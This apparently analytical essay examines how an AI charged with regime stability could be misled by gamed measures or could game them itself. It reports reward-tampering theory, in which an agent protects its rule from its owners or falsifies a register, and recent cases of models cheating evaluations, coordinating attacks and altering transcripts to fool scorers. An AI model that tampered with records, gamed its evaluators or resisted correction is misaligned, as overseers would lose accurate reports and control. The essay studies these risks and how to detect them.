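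A model can raise its improvement score by giving worse first answers, and the score alone would not reveal this. Kumar and colleagues measure accuracy on each attempt separately, which would expose it. A ministry that rewards a fall in incidents likewise needs the number of incidents both before and after the fall.

There appears to be no published case of a language model creating a problem to earn a reward for solving it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, describes models that hard-coded answers to tests, retrieved known solutions, and attacked outside systems, apparently in order to cheat, but it describes no model that created the problem it was rewarded for solving.

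The idea that an AI would provoke unrest to raise its score is therefore still conjecture. The game-playing agents found their loops through long practice in simulation, where a lap takes seconds. A provoked riot could take weeks, and an AI would have few chances to practise in a real province. A capable language model might not need the practice, because it could work out the +0.70 from the scoring rule alone. Safety training might stop it from acting on the result, but an AI that only decides where to send riot police might never face an explicit choice about whether to provoke unrest.

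## Officials and citizens who game the measure

An AI told to keep a regime stable can also fail because people who know what it measures manipulate the information it receives. A county chief may hold back a complaint, a petitioner may threaten a march she has no plans to join, or a man may report his neighbour as a subversive because he wants the neighbour's flat. In these cases, known as adversarial Goodhart, the AI may follow its orders carefully and still act on false information.

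### Campbell's law

Campbell's law, which the social psychologist Donald Campbell set out in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime, whose main effect, he wrote, was to corrupt the crime figures. In Washington, where police commanders could lose their posts if crime did not fall, officers valued a growing share of stolen goods at under $50, which kept those thefts out of the main crime index. China's petition rankings, which led officials to intercept petitioners, also fit the law.

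Manheim and Garrabrant model Campbell's law with two players. The regulator chooses a measure, M, for its goal, G. The agent sees that choice, picks a second measure that correlates with M and suits its own goal, and selects cases on that second measure. When the regulator later selects on M, it chooses from cases the agent has already sorted, so M is a worse guide to G than before.

Random errors in a risk score, such as a clerk counting a march twice, could occur in any district. People who game the measure have seen it before they act, so they can introduce errors where they help most. As with provoked incidents, there is no sign of these errors in old records.

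### What one prefecture kept from its superiors

The best evidence of officials sorting cases in this way comes from the emails of a Communist Party propaganda department in south central China, which were leaked online in December 2014. The department served a prefecture, the level of government between county and province. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) calls it J. Prefecture. One of the department's tasks was to watch the internet for public anger and report it to the province. The emails included 643 of its monitoring reports, which described 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014. Some reports went to the province under subject lines such as "Provincial Leaders Please Inspect", while others stayed inside the prefecture. Pan and Chen could therefore compare what the department knew with what it passed on.

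They focused on January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. After removing exact duplicates, they had 1,412 complaints, of which the department had sent 590 (42 per cent) to the province.

| Subject of complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
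| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as pollution or schools | about 1,010 | about 430 | 43% |

The article's text gives the first share as 31 per cent, but its counts give 22 per cent. Six of the twelve counties had ties, meaning that at least two of the prefecture's 14 top leaders came from the county or had worked there.

The department told the province about a police station chief in one county who had reportedly tortured suspects into confessing. It withheld a complaint from another county, where enforcement officers had reportedly beaten people for amusement outside a provincial conference on petitions and stability maintenance.

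Pan and Chen checked whether the department was passing on the most important or reliable complaints, or those that only the province could deal with. After they accounted for these explanations, a complaint about the prefecture's own wrongdoing was still 21 percentage points less likely to reach the province. The gap between connected and unconnected counties was 11 points, but this result is less secure because it was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the regression. Wording mattered even more, with the most positively worded complaints 51 points more likely to reach the province than the most negative. The reports also summed up the public mood, and only 20 called it negative, each time with a qualification.

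Nobody had to write a false report to do this. A department that keeps sending real complaints upward appears to be doing its job, and Pan and Chen think it is less likely to be punished than officials who invent economic statistics. Its head also owes his promotion to the prefecture's leaders, not to the propaganda department above him.

The reporting rate, r, was a single number in the example province, but in J. Prefecture it depended on whom the complaint accused. Suppose a connected county has 60 complaints of wrongdoing and an unconnected one has 50. At the rates in the table, the province hears of 23 from the first and 25 from the second, so it investigates the unconnected county even though the connected one has more complaints. Correcting for the prefecture's overall forwarding rate of 42 per cent would not help, because it would scale both numbers up by the same factor and leave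 their order unchanged. An AI trained on the forwarded complaints would learn the same bias and treat the leaders' home counties as the calm ones.

The evidence covers one prefecture and one channel, and nobody can fully authenticate the leaked archive, though its size and complexity make a forgery unlikely. Provincial leaders may have heard the missing complaints by telephone or from the police. Pan and Chen reply that other channels would have made concealment riskier, so finding it anyway is more significant. They also found that top officials faced similar career incentives in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures. J. Prefecture therefore looks typical, although similar incentives don't prove similar behaviour.

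### Threats as a way to be heard

Citizens can lower a stability measure by making themselves look more dangerous than they are. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether this works. They posted requests for help with *dibao*, a cash payment for people below a minimum income, on the online forums of 2,103 Chinese county governments. Some counties, chosen at random, received only the request. In others, the writer also hinted at collective action, threatened to tell higher levels of government, or claimed to be a loyal, longtime Party member.

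About a third of counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, while Party membership made no clear difference. Counties that received the hint of collective action were also more likely to reply publicly. Counties were assigned messages at random, so the threats very probably caused the difference. But the experiment asked only for information, so it can't show that a threat would have won anyone the money.

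Many Chinese petitioners seem to agree with the common saying that a big disturbance brings a big solution, a small disturbance brings a small one, and no disturbance brings none.

Suppose an AI sorts complaints by the risk of protest. Of 1,000 people with complaints, 50 are prepared to protest, and at first only those 50 threaten to. The AI is therefore right every time it gives a threat priority. Once others learn that threats get faster attention, another 450 people add one to their complaints, and only one threat in ten is serious. If the AI learns to discount written threats and wait for stronger evidence, such as an actual crowd, people have a reason to gather one. The measure then helps cause the incidents it was used to forecast, which is the second half of Campbell's law.

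People will exaggerate the threat they pose only if doing so brings help rather than the police. The Chongqing patent, for example, counts inflammatory posts towards a petitioner's risk rating. If the same AI hands out help and keeps the list of dangerous people, people with nothing left to lose may make loud threats while those with jobs and children stay silent. The score would then partly measure how much people have to lose by attracting attention.

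### Vendors and denouncers

The companies that sell these systems can game the figures a ministry uses to judge them. In the example province, a program that flagged nobody would miss all 100 plotters among the one million adults, yet it would be 99.99 per cent accurate, which is higher than the 99 per cent test discussed earlier.

ShotSpotter, an American system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police, shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on how accuracy is defined. Its maker has advertised accuracy of 97 per cent, but the calculation relied on police forces to report mistakes, so unreported mistakes counted as successes. In 2021, Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after roughly 9 per cent of them. That isn't the true accuracy either, since people who fire guns often leave before the police arrive.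 A city could buy the system because of the advertised figure and never learn the true one. The problem is worse for a political risk score, because a person wrongly flagged has little chance of getting the mistake recorded.

People made false reports about one another long before software existed. The sociologist Reinhard Mann sampled 825 Düsseldorf files of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, and found that about a quarter of the cases began with a report from the public. He identified a private conflict as the motive in 37 per cent of these reports and loyalty to the regime in 24 per cent, and could find no motive for the rest. An officer who received such a report could at least question the accuser. The design in the Guizhou patent would draw on reports of a person's personality and emotional state, so a hostile relative or colleague could raise someone's score without making any accusation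 that police could check. A language model could also help one accuser write twenty reports in different styles, and a system that treats agreement between sources as confirmation would count them as independent evidence.

Officials can do something similar to each other by choosing which true complaints to pass on. In J. Prefecture, complaints about wrongdoing in counties where leaders had no connections reached the province slightly more often than ordinary complaints about schools or pollution. The difference could easily be chance, but we would expect it if leaders were happy to report bad news from those counties.

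### What people leave unsaid

People most often game a measure of discontent by saying nothing. In 1991 Timur Kuran used preference falsification, his term for such concealment, to explain why the East European revolutions had surprised nearly everybody. In his model, a person who openly opposes the government risks punishment, but the risk shrinks as more people join in. A person who feigns support suffers the discomfort of living a lie. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of public opposition at which speaking out becomes the better choice.

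One of Kuran's examples has ten people with thresholds, in per cent of the population, of

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100.

In a group of ten people, only the first publicly opposes the government, and the second will join once public opposition reaches 20 per cent. If some unpleasant experience lowers the second person's threshold to 10 per cent, opposition spreads from person to person, as in Granovetter's crowd of rioters, until it reaches 90 per cent. Kuran adds that people conceal their thresholds as well as their opinions. A sentiment score would have stayed at 10 per cent opposition for years, up to the day before the collapse.

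How much people conceal varies, so a government can't correct its polls by subtracting a standard amount for fear. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly. Support was only 50 to 70 per cent in list experiments, in which respondents reveal how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. But when Timothy Frye and colleagues used the same technique in Russia in 2015, most of Vladimir Putin's high approval rating appeared to be real.

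In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025), the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that this concealment also damages AI. Citizens who fear punishment leave less useful information in the data, so the more a state represses, the worse its AI performs. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and tested it on censorship, where an AI has to recognise politically sensitive posts. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an earlier version of the study, in which Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a Chinese social media company's model that scores how sensitive a post is.

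The 2025 version reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. According to the abstract of the earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people reveal what they really think during crises. A model trained on guarded speech is then given language that was rare in its training data, just when the government most needs the model. By Farrell's account, Yang also found that adding more posts of the same kind barely improved accuracy, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users had not faced the same censorship, improved it significantly.

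Censored text can shape a model even if nobody uses it to train a censor. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives than embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, did. Baidu Baike is also much larger, with over 27 million entries to Chinese-language Wikipedia's 1.3 million (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). A sentiment model built on such text could misjudge the tone of a post about a protest even if no citizen had tried to mislead it.

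Foreign data may be a limited remedy. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that political talk on Western platforms differs from the puns and euphemisms people use on Weibo. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, suggests that Chinese users of Western platforms should write plainly so that censors can't harvest their coded language, which would be a deliberate attempt to deny the AI training data.

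Today's language models probably weaken part of Yang's argument. They learn from text from all over the world, and his result with Twitter data suggests that this should help them recognise dissent. But being able to recognise a new pun doesn't reveal opinions that nobody has posted. An AI that estimates a regime's stability also needs information about those opinions, while a censor only has to deal with what people write, so the data problem should be harder for the AI than for the systems Yang tested.

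### Reading the complaints directly

An AI could avoid much of this problem by reading complaints directly online instead of relying on officials' reports. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture hid complaints from the province, but it could censor only the websites that the prefecture ran. Those sites carried 16 per cent of the complaints, and most of the rest stayed public.

Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding three years of strikes in Weibo posts would take only 2,080 hours, about one person's working year, and a language model could now do it much faster. Such tools are already used for censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked data set of 133,000 pieces of content with instructions for an AI. TechCrunch, which reported on the leak in March 2025, found in it a business owner's complaint about police officers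 shaking down entrepreneurs, the kind of message J. Prefecture tended to withhold.

China's leaders also want information that their own officials haven't filtered. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes systems that send data from cameras and other sensors to command centres before local bureaucrats can alter it. Two regional systems already cover more than 20 per cent of the population, though information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials.

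The reply succeeds against officials who hide complaints. Suppose that 400 of the example province's 1,000 grievances appear online. If officials forward 42 per cent of them, the central government learns of 168. An AI that reads the 84 per cent posted on sites outside local control finds 336, twice as many, including those that accuse the officials themselves.

An AI that reads public posts is less effective against citizens who censor themselves than against officials who hide complaints. If people learn that the AI reads everything and half of them stop posting, 200 complaints appear and the AI sees 168, leaving the capital no better informed than it was before using the AI. It may even be worse informed, since the people who stop posting are likely to be those with the most dangerous things to report. The loss is also harder to detect, because an auditor can check officials' reports against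 public posts but has no second record of complaints that citizens never post. If the AI is scored on the number of complaints, the fall from 336 to 168 would count as an improvement.

Whether posting would halve depends on what posts lead to. People in J. Prefecture complained openly in 2014 despite extensive censorship, presumably because they thought it might help and would do them little harm. More people might post if an AI's reading led to repaired roads and dismissed police chiefs, and fewer would if each complaint raised the writer's risk score. A stability objective allows the AI to be used either way, but counting complaints as instability favours using it to score the people who complain.

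Officials would also adapt to the measure. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly cheerful ones that change the subject. An AI that measured public mood from the same platforms would have to distinguish these posts from sincere ones. Local leaders who could no longer withhold a complaint could still pressure the person who wrote it.

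Sensors that bypass both officials and posts can still miss what people mean by their actions. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings, many carrying national flags. Weber writes that the authorities had cameras and drones to watch the rides for weeks but were still shocked. Cameras could count the bicycles but not show whether the riders meant anything political, and perhaps most did not.

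Pan and Chen suggest that superiors who suspect concealment also sometimes leave it alone, because they can then plead ignorance and blame the level below if a scandal breaks. Weber sees a similar danger in knowing too much for Beijing, whose security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these deflect anger from the centre. Citizens who believe the centre can see everything may ask why it has done nothing about their grievances.

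## Tampering with the sensors and the record

Cameras that send pictures straight to the capital bypass local officials only if nobody tampers with the cameras. A petition register has the same weakness. An official who has a petitioner's entry deleted after she registers is tampering with the record, whereas keeping her off the train to Beijing suppresses her report before it reaches the register.

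Suppression gets harder as grievances grow, because it means finding and stopping each person who might complain, while tampering requires only access to an instrument or a ledger. For an AI that can write to a ministry's databases, deleting a thousand entries would take hardly more effort than deleting ten.

### When the score stops carrying information

Suppose that serious grievances in the example province triple from 1,000 to 3,000, and that one in ten still leads to an incident.

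| State of the register | Score with 1,000 grievances | Score with 3,000 grievances |
|---|---|---|
| Officials report 90% of incidents | 90 | 270 |
| Officials report 20% of incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Officials report 90%, and a clerk deletes half the entries | 45 | 135 |
| An AI replaces the total with its target of 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI blocks or deletes a fixed share of reports, the score is too low but still triples when grievances triple, so the minister can see that something has gone wrong. If the AI instead records the target score of 20 regardless of the number of grievances, he can't learn anything about that number from the score. If he initially thought that 1,000 and 3,000 grievances were equally likely, he should still think so after reading it. In symbols, P(N | M) = P(N), where N is the number of grievances and M is the score.

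Real counts vary, so a score of exactly 20 every year would look odd. Figures that varied randomly around 20 would look natural, but they would contain just as little information about grievances.

### The theory of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed when an AI that maximizes reward would gain by interfering with the process that produces the reward. That process has a reward function, which turns information about the world into a number, and a mechanism that supplies the information. In the province, the reward function might subtract one point for each registered incident, and the register supplies the information.

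An agent can tamper with the reward function by rewriting the rule or by influencing the feedback people use to correct it. It can also leave the rule alone and tamper with the input by falsifying the register.

Let S<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time t and Θ<sub>t</sub> the rule then in force. A standard agent chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

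The AI can raise this sum by improving later states or by changing the rules used to score them, and the sum does not show which it did. It can also raise the sum by falsifying inputs, because in practice the rules are applied to observations of the state.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent is supposed to collect diamonds but starts with a rule that mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the rule, and stepping on certain squares changes it. A standard agent does best by making the rule reward both objects and then collecting both.

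One remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by its current rule, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the rule. Its later actions will still follow whatever rule is in force at the time. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current rule, even from its owners, and in the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current rule would govern all its later actions has no reason to resist correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds. A ministry that later wanted to add a penalty for deaths in custody would need the second kind of agent.

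Judging by the current rule does not protect the register from tampering, because that rule still rewards a false entry. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider a proposal to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An AI that deleted a petition would still believe that the petitioner came, so it would gain nothing from the deletion.

The five-year example from the province shows how the remedies change the AI's best plan. Officials now report 90 per cent of incidents under every plan, the AI loses a point per incident, and any tampering takes effect in the second year.

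| Plan | Five-year reward, standard agent | Judged by the current rule | Judged by the current rule and the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve 30% of open grievances each year | −640 | −640 | −710 |
| Prevent protest (p falls to 2%) | −270 | −270 | −300 |
| Empty the register | −90 | −90 | −1,500 |
| Reverse the rule, so that incidents earn points | +1,170 | −1,350 | −1,500 |

The standard agent reverses its reward rule. An agent that judges outcomes by its current rule empties the register instead. If its rewards are also based on its beliefs, it stops tampering and prevents protest, which still earns far more reward than resolving grievances. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs remove incentives to tamper but leave open how to specify a good reward.

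Some proposed agents learn what their owners want. One design treats the owners' corrections as evidence about a fixed goal. It can't gain by changing that goal, although it might press its owners for more evidence, even by interrogating them. Another design follows the rule that its owners would have set if the agent had behaved in some fixed, safe way. Both designs protect the rule from tampering, but not the record that the rule is applied to. A reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input could in principle give no reward for tampering, but writing one that detects every form of it may be as hard as programming the right behaviour directly.

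The guarantees have conditions that a ministry could easily break. The reward function has to be able to read the agent's beliefs, which is difficult when the agent is a large neural network. The rule also has to be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If the ministry also used the rule to decide which county chiefs to promote, the AI could change the chiefs' behaviour by changing the rule, so it would again have a reason to change it.

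Everitt and colleagues add that an agent has less reason to falsify an input that it also relies on, since it would lose information it needs. A stability AI might well use police cameras to decide what to do while the ministry judged it by the petition register, so it could empty the register without losing its view of the streets.

This theory describes what a capable agent would gain by tampering, but does not predict that a particular system will try. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent has an incentive to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. In the province, the agent could therefore have an incentive to tamper with the auditors as well as the files.

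### The petitions that officials paid to delete

Chinese officials had a similar incentive and acted on it. For *Petitioning Beijing*, Li, Liu and O'Brien (2012) interviewed 30 petitioners and six officials, including three Beijing police officers, about a wave of petitioning that began in 2003. They date the first monthly rankings of provinces to late 2004, slightly earlier than Caixin does. The rankings counted "non-normal" petitioning, such as protests in Tiananmen Square. Police took these petitioners to Majialou, a holding centre in the Beijing suburbs, where staff registered them and told their home governments to collect them.

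The pressure grew in 2006, when central directives threatened local leaders with penalties ranging from pay cuts to prosecution. In Henan, a prefectural Party secretary who wanted promotion reportedly feared that rivals would use his prefecture's poor ranking against him, and pressed its counties to bring the number down.

When interception and threats failed, local officials turned to what they called "registration cancellation". They bribed staff at Majialou and at the State Bureau of Letters and Visits, which ran the national petition register, to delete petitions before they were permanently recorded. Some wealthier local governments rented offices inside the bureau and paid receptionists to send petitioners there. Others paid Beijing police to take detained petitioners to a local government's liaison office instead of Majialou, so that no entry was made. The police officers interviewed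 put the price at 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per person.

Two county officials in Henan told their subordinates, "Cancelling registrations causes a financial loss, but not cancelling them produces a political loss." They were right under the rankings, but cancelling a registration left the petitioner, who had often waited several days just for a form, with no case on file.

The South China Morning Post's *Corruption at top rung of China’s ancient petition system* cites a prosecutors' magazine's account of how Xu Jie, the bureau's former deputy head, and his subordinates helped local governments alter the details of cases so that they never appeared in the records. Xu had taken gifts and cash worth 5.5 million yuan, and was sentenced to 13 years in prison in 2015.

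Nobody seems to know how many petitions disappeared this way. In late 2006 the bureau recorded its first fall in registered petitions since its founding in 2000. The register alone could not show whether fewer people were coming or officials were deleting more entries. However, long-time petitioners and Beijing police estimated that the number of petitioners living in the capital shrank by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008, so much of the fall was probably real. Li and colleagues attribute it largely to repression and give little reason to think that grievances fell as well.

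Officials have also tampered with physical sensors. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, environmental officials in Xi'an and their accomplices stuffed cotton yarn into an air-quality monitor in early 2016 and then deleted the surveillance footage. Caixin Global's *Seven imprisoned for stuffing cotton into air pollution monitors to skew readings* (2017) describes this as one of a string of cases in which officials falsified air data to improve their own performance appraisals. The monitor bypassed local reporting by automatically sending its readings to Beijing every hour. By the time investigators uncovered the fraud, the false data had gone into a national ranking of 74 cities and reached China's cabinet, the State Council.

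### AI systems that target their scorers

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting information about hidden tests instead of solving the problem.

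| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The middle estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its testers could examine the model's work and recalculate the score, but a minister who receives a single number for a province would not know that it needed recalculating.

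Most of this was gaming a test, which is milder than altering a record. In July, agents went further during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Large numbers of them were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answers.

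Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, so they looked for ways to alter them. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained alterations. All the alterations the investigators saw were small tests, though they acknowledge they may have missed others. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied.

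The impossible tasks are the closest parallel to a stability objective, because a ministry that demands zero incidents from a province of a million people has probably also set a task that can't be done honestly. The false belief also means that an AI might falsify records that nobody uses to judge it.

Some of the agents took risks to gather information for the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. That behaviour does not fit the theory of a lone reward-maximizer. METR attributes participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help peers. If several AI systems managed different provinces, one might therefore help another falsify its record without gaining anything itself.

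*CheatBench* (2026), which gives agents opportunities to cheat in ten categories of work, also finds cheating common among current systems. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents that build machine-learning software frequently manipulated the evaluation when they could edit its code. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models set their own rewards by grading their own work, and inflating the grade earned more reward than attempting the task honestly. That experiment used only two small models and three tasks, but a ministry would recreate its conditions if the AI managing a province also wrote the reports on its condition.

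*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It rates the evidence for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of the studies' quality, not a probability. The two studies it assessed agreed, and in one of them gaming simple tasks led to direct tampering with the reward. But the behaviour was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it excludes the events of June and July 2026, which make it hard to maintain that such behaviour is confined to contrived demonstrations. Those events still come from technical tests, in which agents can try thousands of things quickly, and no published case shows an AI falsifying a government's records to improve its own score.

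### Why stability sensors are unusually exposed

The sensors that register discontent include clerks, journalists, police officers and informers. Unlike air monitors, these people have careers and families, which makes them vulnerable to threats, bribes and dismissal. An AI with influence over the security services would already have the means to apply this pressure. For example, it might recommend transferring a police chief whose district files too many reports of discontent, and the transfer would look like ordinary management.

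Tampering is also hard to distinguish from governing when the sensors are human. A newspaper that reports a strike informs both officials in the capital and other workers, who may join in. Closing the paper removes a sensor and may prevent a protest. An AI could justify the closure solely as a way to prevent the protest, and the minister would have no obvious reason to object, even though he would lose one of his few independent sources on the province.

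Low unrest scores also usually go unchecked. Suppose the ministry audits every province with a score above 50. Ten provinces each have 100 incidents. Nine report honestly and score 90, but an AI in the tenth has set its score to 20. The auditors visit the nine, find serious unrest and accurate registers, and conclude that registers can be trusted. Nobody visits the tenth, and its managers may be commended for the low score. As the ministry does more audits under this rule, it becomes more confident in the registers, even though it never audits the low-scoring provinces, where tampering would occur.

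In Xi'an, the central monitoring agency caught the fraud because its experts investigated unusually low pollution readings. They could compare one station with its neighbours, and they had no stake in the city's figures. A ruler who has promised order benefits from low figures for unrest, and so has less reason to question them.

### Signs of tampering

The stability score alone may show no sign of tampering. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if tampering with the software around an AI model leaves the outputs unchanged, no number of outputs can reveal it. In the paper's tests, more capable evaluators accepted 94.1 per cent of tampered outputs on average, compared with 88.6 per cent for simple rule-based ones. A digital fingerprint of the software detected such changes without examining any outputs. A fingerprint of each day's petition register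 would similarly expose a later deletion, but not an entry that was false or missing from the start.

A better sign of tampering is a score that doesn't change when events should change it. If a factory closes owing wages to 2,000 people and complaints in the district stay flat, the score is probably missing real grievances. The cause could be fear or blocked reports as well as tampering, so the analyst needs to check the record. The State Bureau gave registered petitioners a referral letter, so a letter with no matching entry in the register is strong evidence of deletion. Edits that cluster just before a monthly ranking are also strong evidence.

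Comparing a sensor with its neighbours can also help reveal tampering. Over three hours on the evening of 5 March 2016, the blocked station in Xi'an recorded a 41 per cent fall in coarse particles, while nearby stations recorded an average rise of 14 per cent. The next afternoon, the blocked station's reading more than doubled within an hour, while the others barely changed. Protest varies more from place to place than air pollution does, so one quiet district among restless ones is only weak evidence of tampering. A jump in a district's figures on the day a new clerk takes over the register is more suspicious.

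An analyst can also watch for requests by the AI for access to the scoring code, or to logs that its work does not require. Such requests deserve an explanation even if the score looks normal. The absence of such requests is less informative. *CheatBench* warns that a low cheating score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities planted for it. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the misbehaviour. METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

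## Rival factions and leaders treated as threats to stability

An AI could not determine from accurate records alone whether it should protect the ruler, the group around him, the party or the institutions, and the same person can protect one of these while endangering another. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army took control little more than a week later, and by the end of the month Mnangagwa was president. An AI protecting Mugabe would have had good reason to treat Mnangagwa and the army's commander as threats, while one protecting the ruling party might have treated the Mugabes as threats instead.

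### Whom each definition makes a threat

| What "the regime" means | What counts as its end | Who looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | He loses office for any reason | Able deputies, heirs, popular generals, a party strong enough to remove him |
| The leading group | Its members lose control of the state | Outsiders, reformers, a ruler or security chief who might purge the others |
| The party | It stops governing | Reformers who would allow competition, factions that might split it, a leader who is ruining it |
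| The institutions | The constitution or the rules for transferring power break down | Plotters, and a ruler who ignores the rules |

If the objective equates the regime with its ruler, the most dangerous people are those who could replace him. They tend to be competent, well connected and in command of troops. An AI can't observe their intentions, so it would probably have to rely on these traits, and it would give its highest risk scores to the ablest people in the government whether or not they were plotting.

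If "the regime" means the leading group, the security services both protect it and endanger it. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria controlled the Soviet security police. His fellow leaders arrested him that June with the army's help, and he was shot in December. An AI protecting the regime would have flagged either Beria or his colleagues as the threat, depending on whether the leading group or Beria's ministry controlled it. Zhou Yongkang, who set up China's stability maintenance offices, was himself treated as a threat within a few years. In 2015 a court jailed him for life for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets, and China's supreme court accused him of unauthorised political activities.

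A ruling party's greatest danger can be its own leader. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Communist Party, gave up its legal monopoly on power in 1990. The head of the KGB and other senior officials decided that he was destroying the state and tried to take over in August 1991. Their coup failed within three days, the authorities suspended the party soon afterwards, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December. The plotters may well have been right that reform threatened the state, but their coup hastened the Soviet Union's end.

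An AI protecting Peru's institutions in 1992 would have had to oppose President Fujimori, who closed the congress and would presumably have given the AI its orders.

The choice of definition also changes the history an AI would learn from. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on how autocratic regimes have ended since 1946. They found that counting every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100 per cent. The second measure would not count a regime as ended if a junta shot the ruler and took his place.

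### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik identified 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

Svolik counted leaders, and many parties and juntas survive the removal of a leader, as Zimbabwe's ruling party did. His figures are therefore strong evidence about threats to rulers but weaker evidence about threats to parties. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that, since the cold war, coups have come to account for a smaller share of removals and popular revolts for a larger one. One reason is that military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990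 but less than 10 per cent by the time of the paper.

Suppose that the regime in the capital of the example province faces these risks each year:

| Cause of the regime's fall | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Popular uprising | 1% |
| Coup | 2% |
| The ruler's errors or a contested succession | 2% |
| Total | 5% |

Four fifths of the risk comes from inside the regime. Protest counts, petitions and sentiment scores mainly track the risk in the first row, so even perfectly accurate ones would miss most of what could bring the regime down. The next table shows what an AI could achieve by acting on the risks in different rows.

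| Result of the AI's work | Risk per year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 60% |
| Uprisings become impossible | 4% | 66% |
| Both palace risks fall by half | 3% | 74% |
| Uprisings become impossible, but the risk of a coup doubles | 6% | 54% |

The outcome in the last row could occur if the government prevented uprisings by giving its security forces more men, weapons and authority, since the same forces could then overthrow it more easily.

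These figures treat the risks as independent, but they are linked. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protests threaten a leader both directly and by making members of his own coalition more likely to defect. If half of the coup risk in the example arose only during mass protests, an AI that prevented such protests would remove 2 of the 5 points of risk instead of 1. The other 3 points would still come from the palace. Gleditsch and his colleagues also argue that mass nonviolent protest tends to endanger a leader more than violent dissent does. A score that gave a small riot more weight than a huge peaceful march would therefore rank the two threats in the wrong order.

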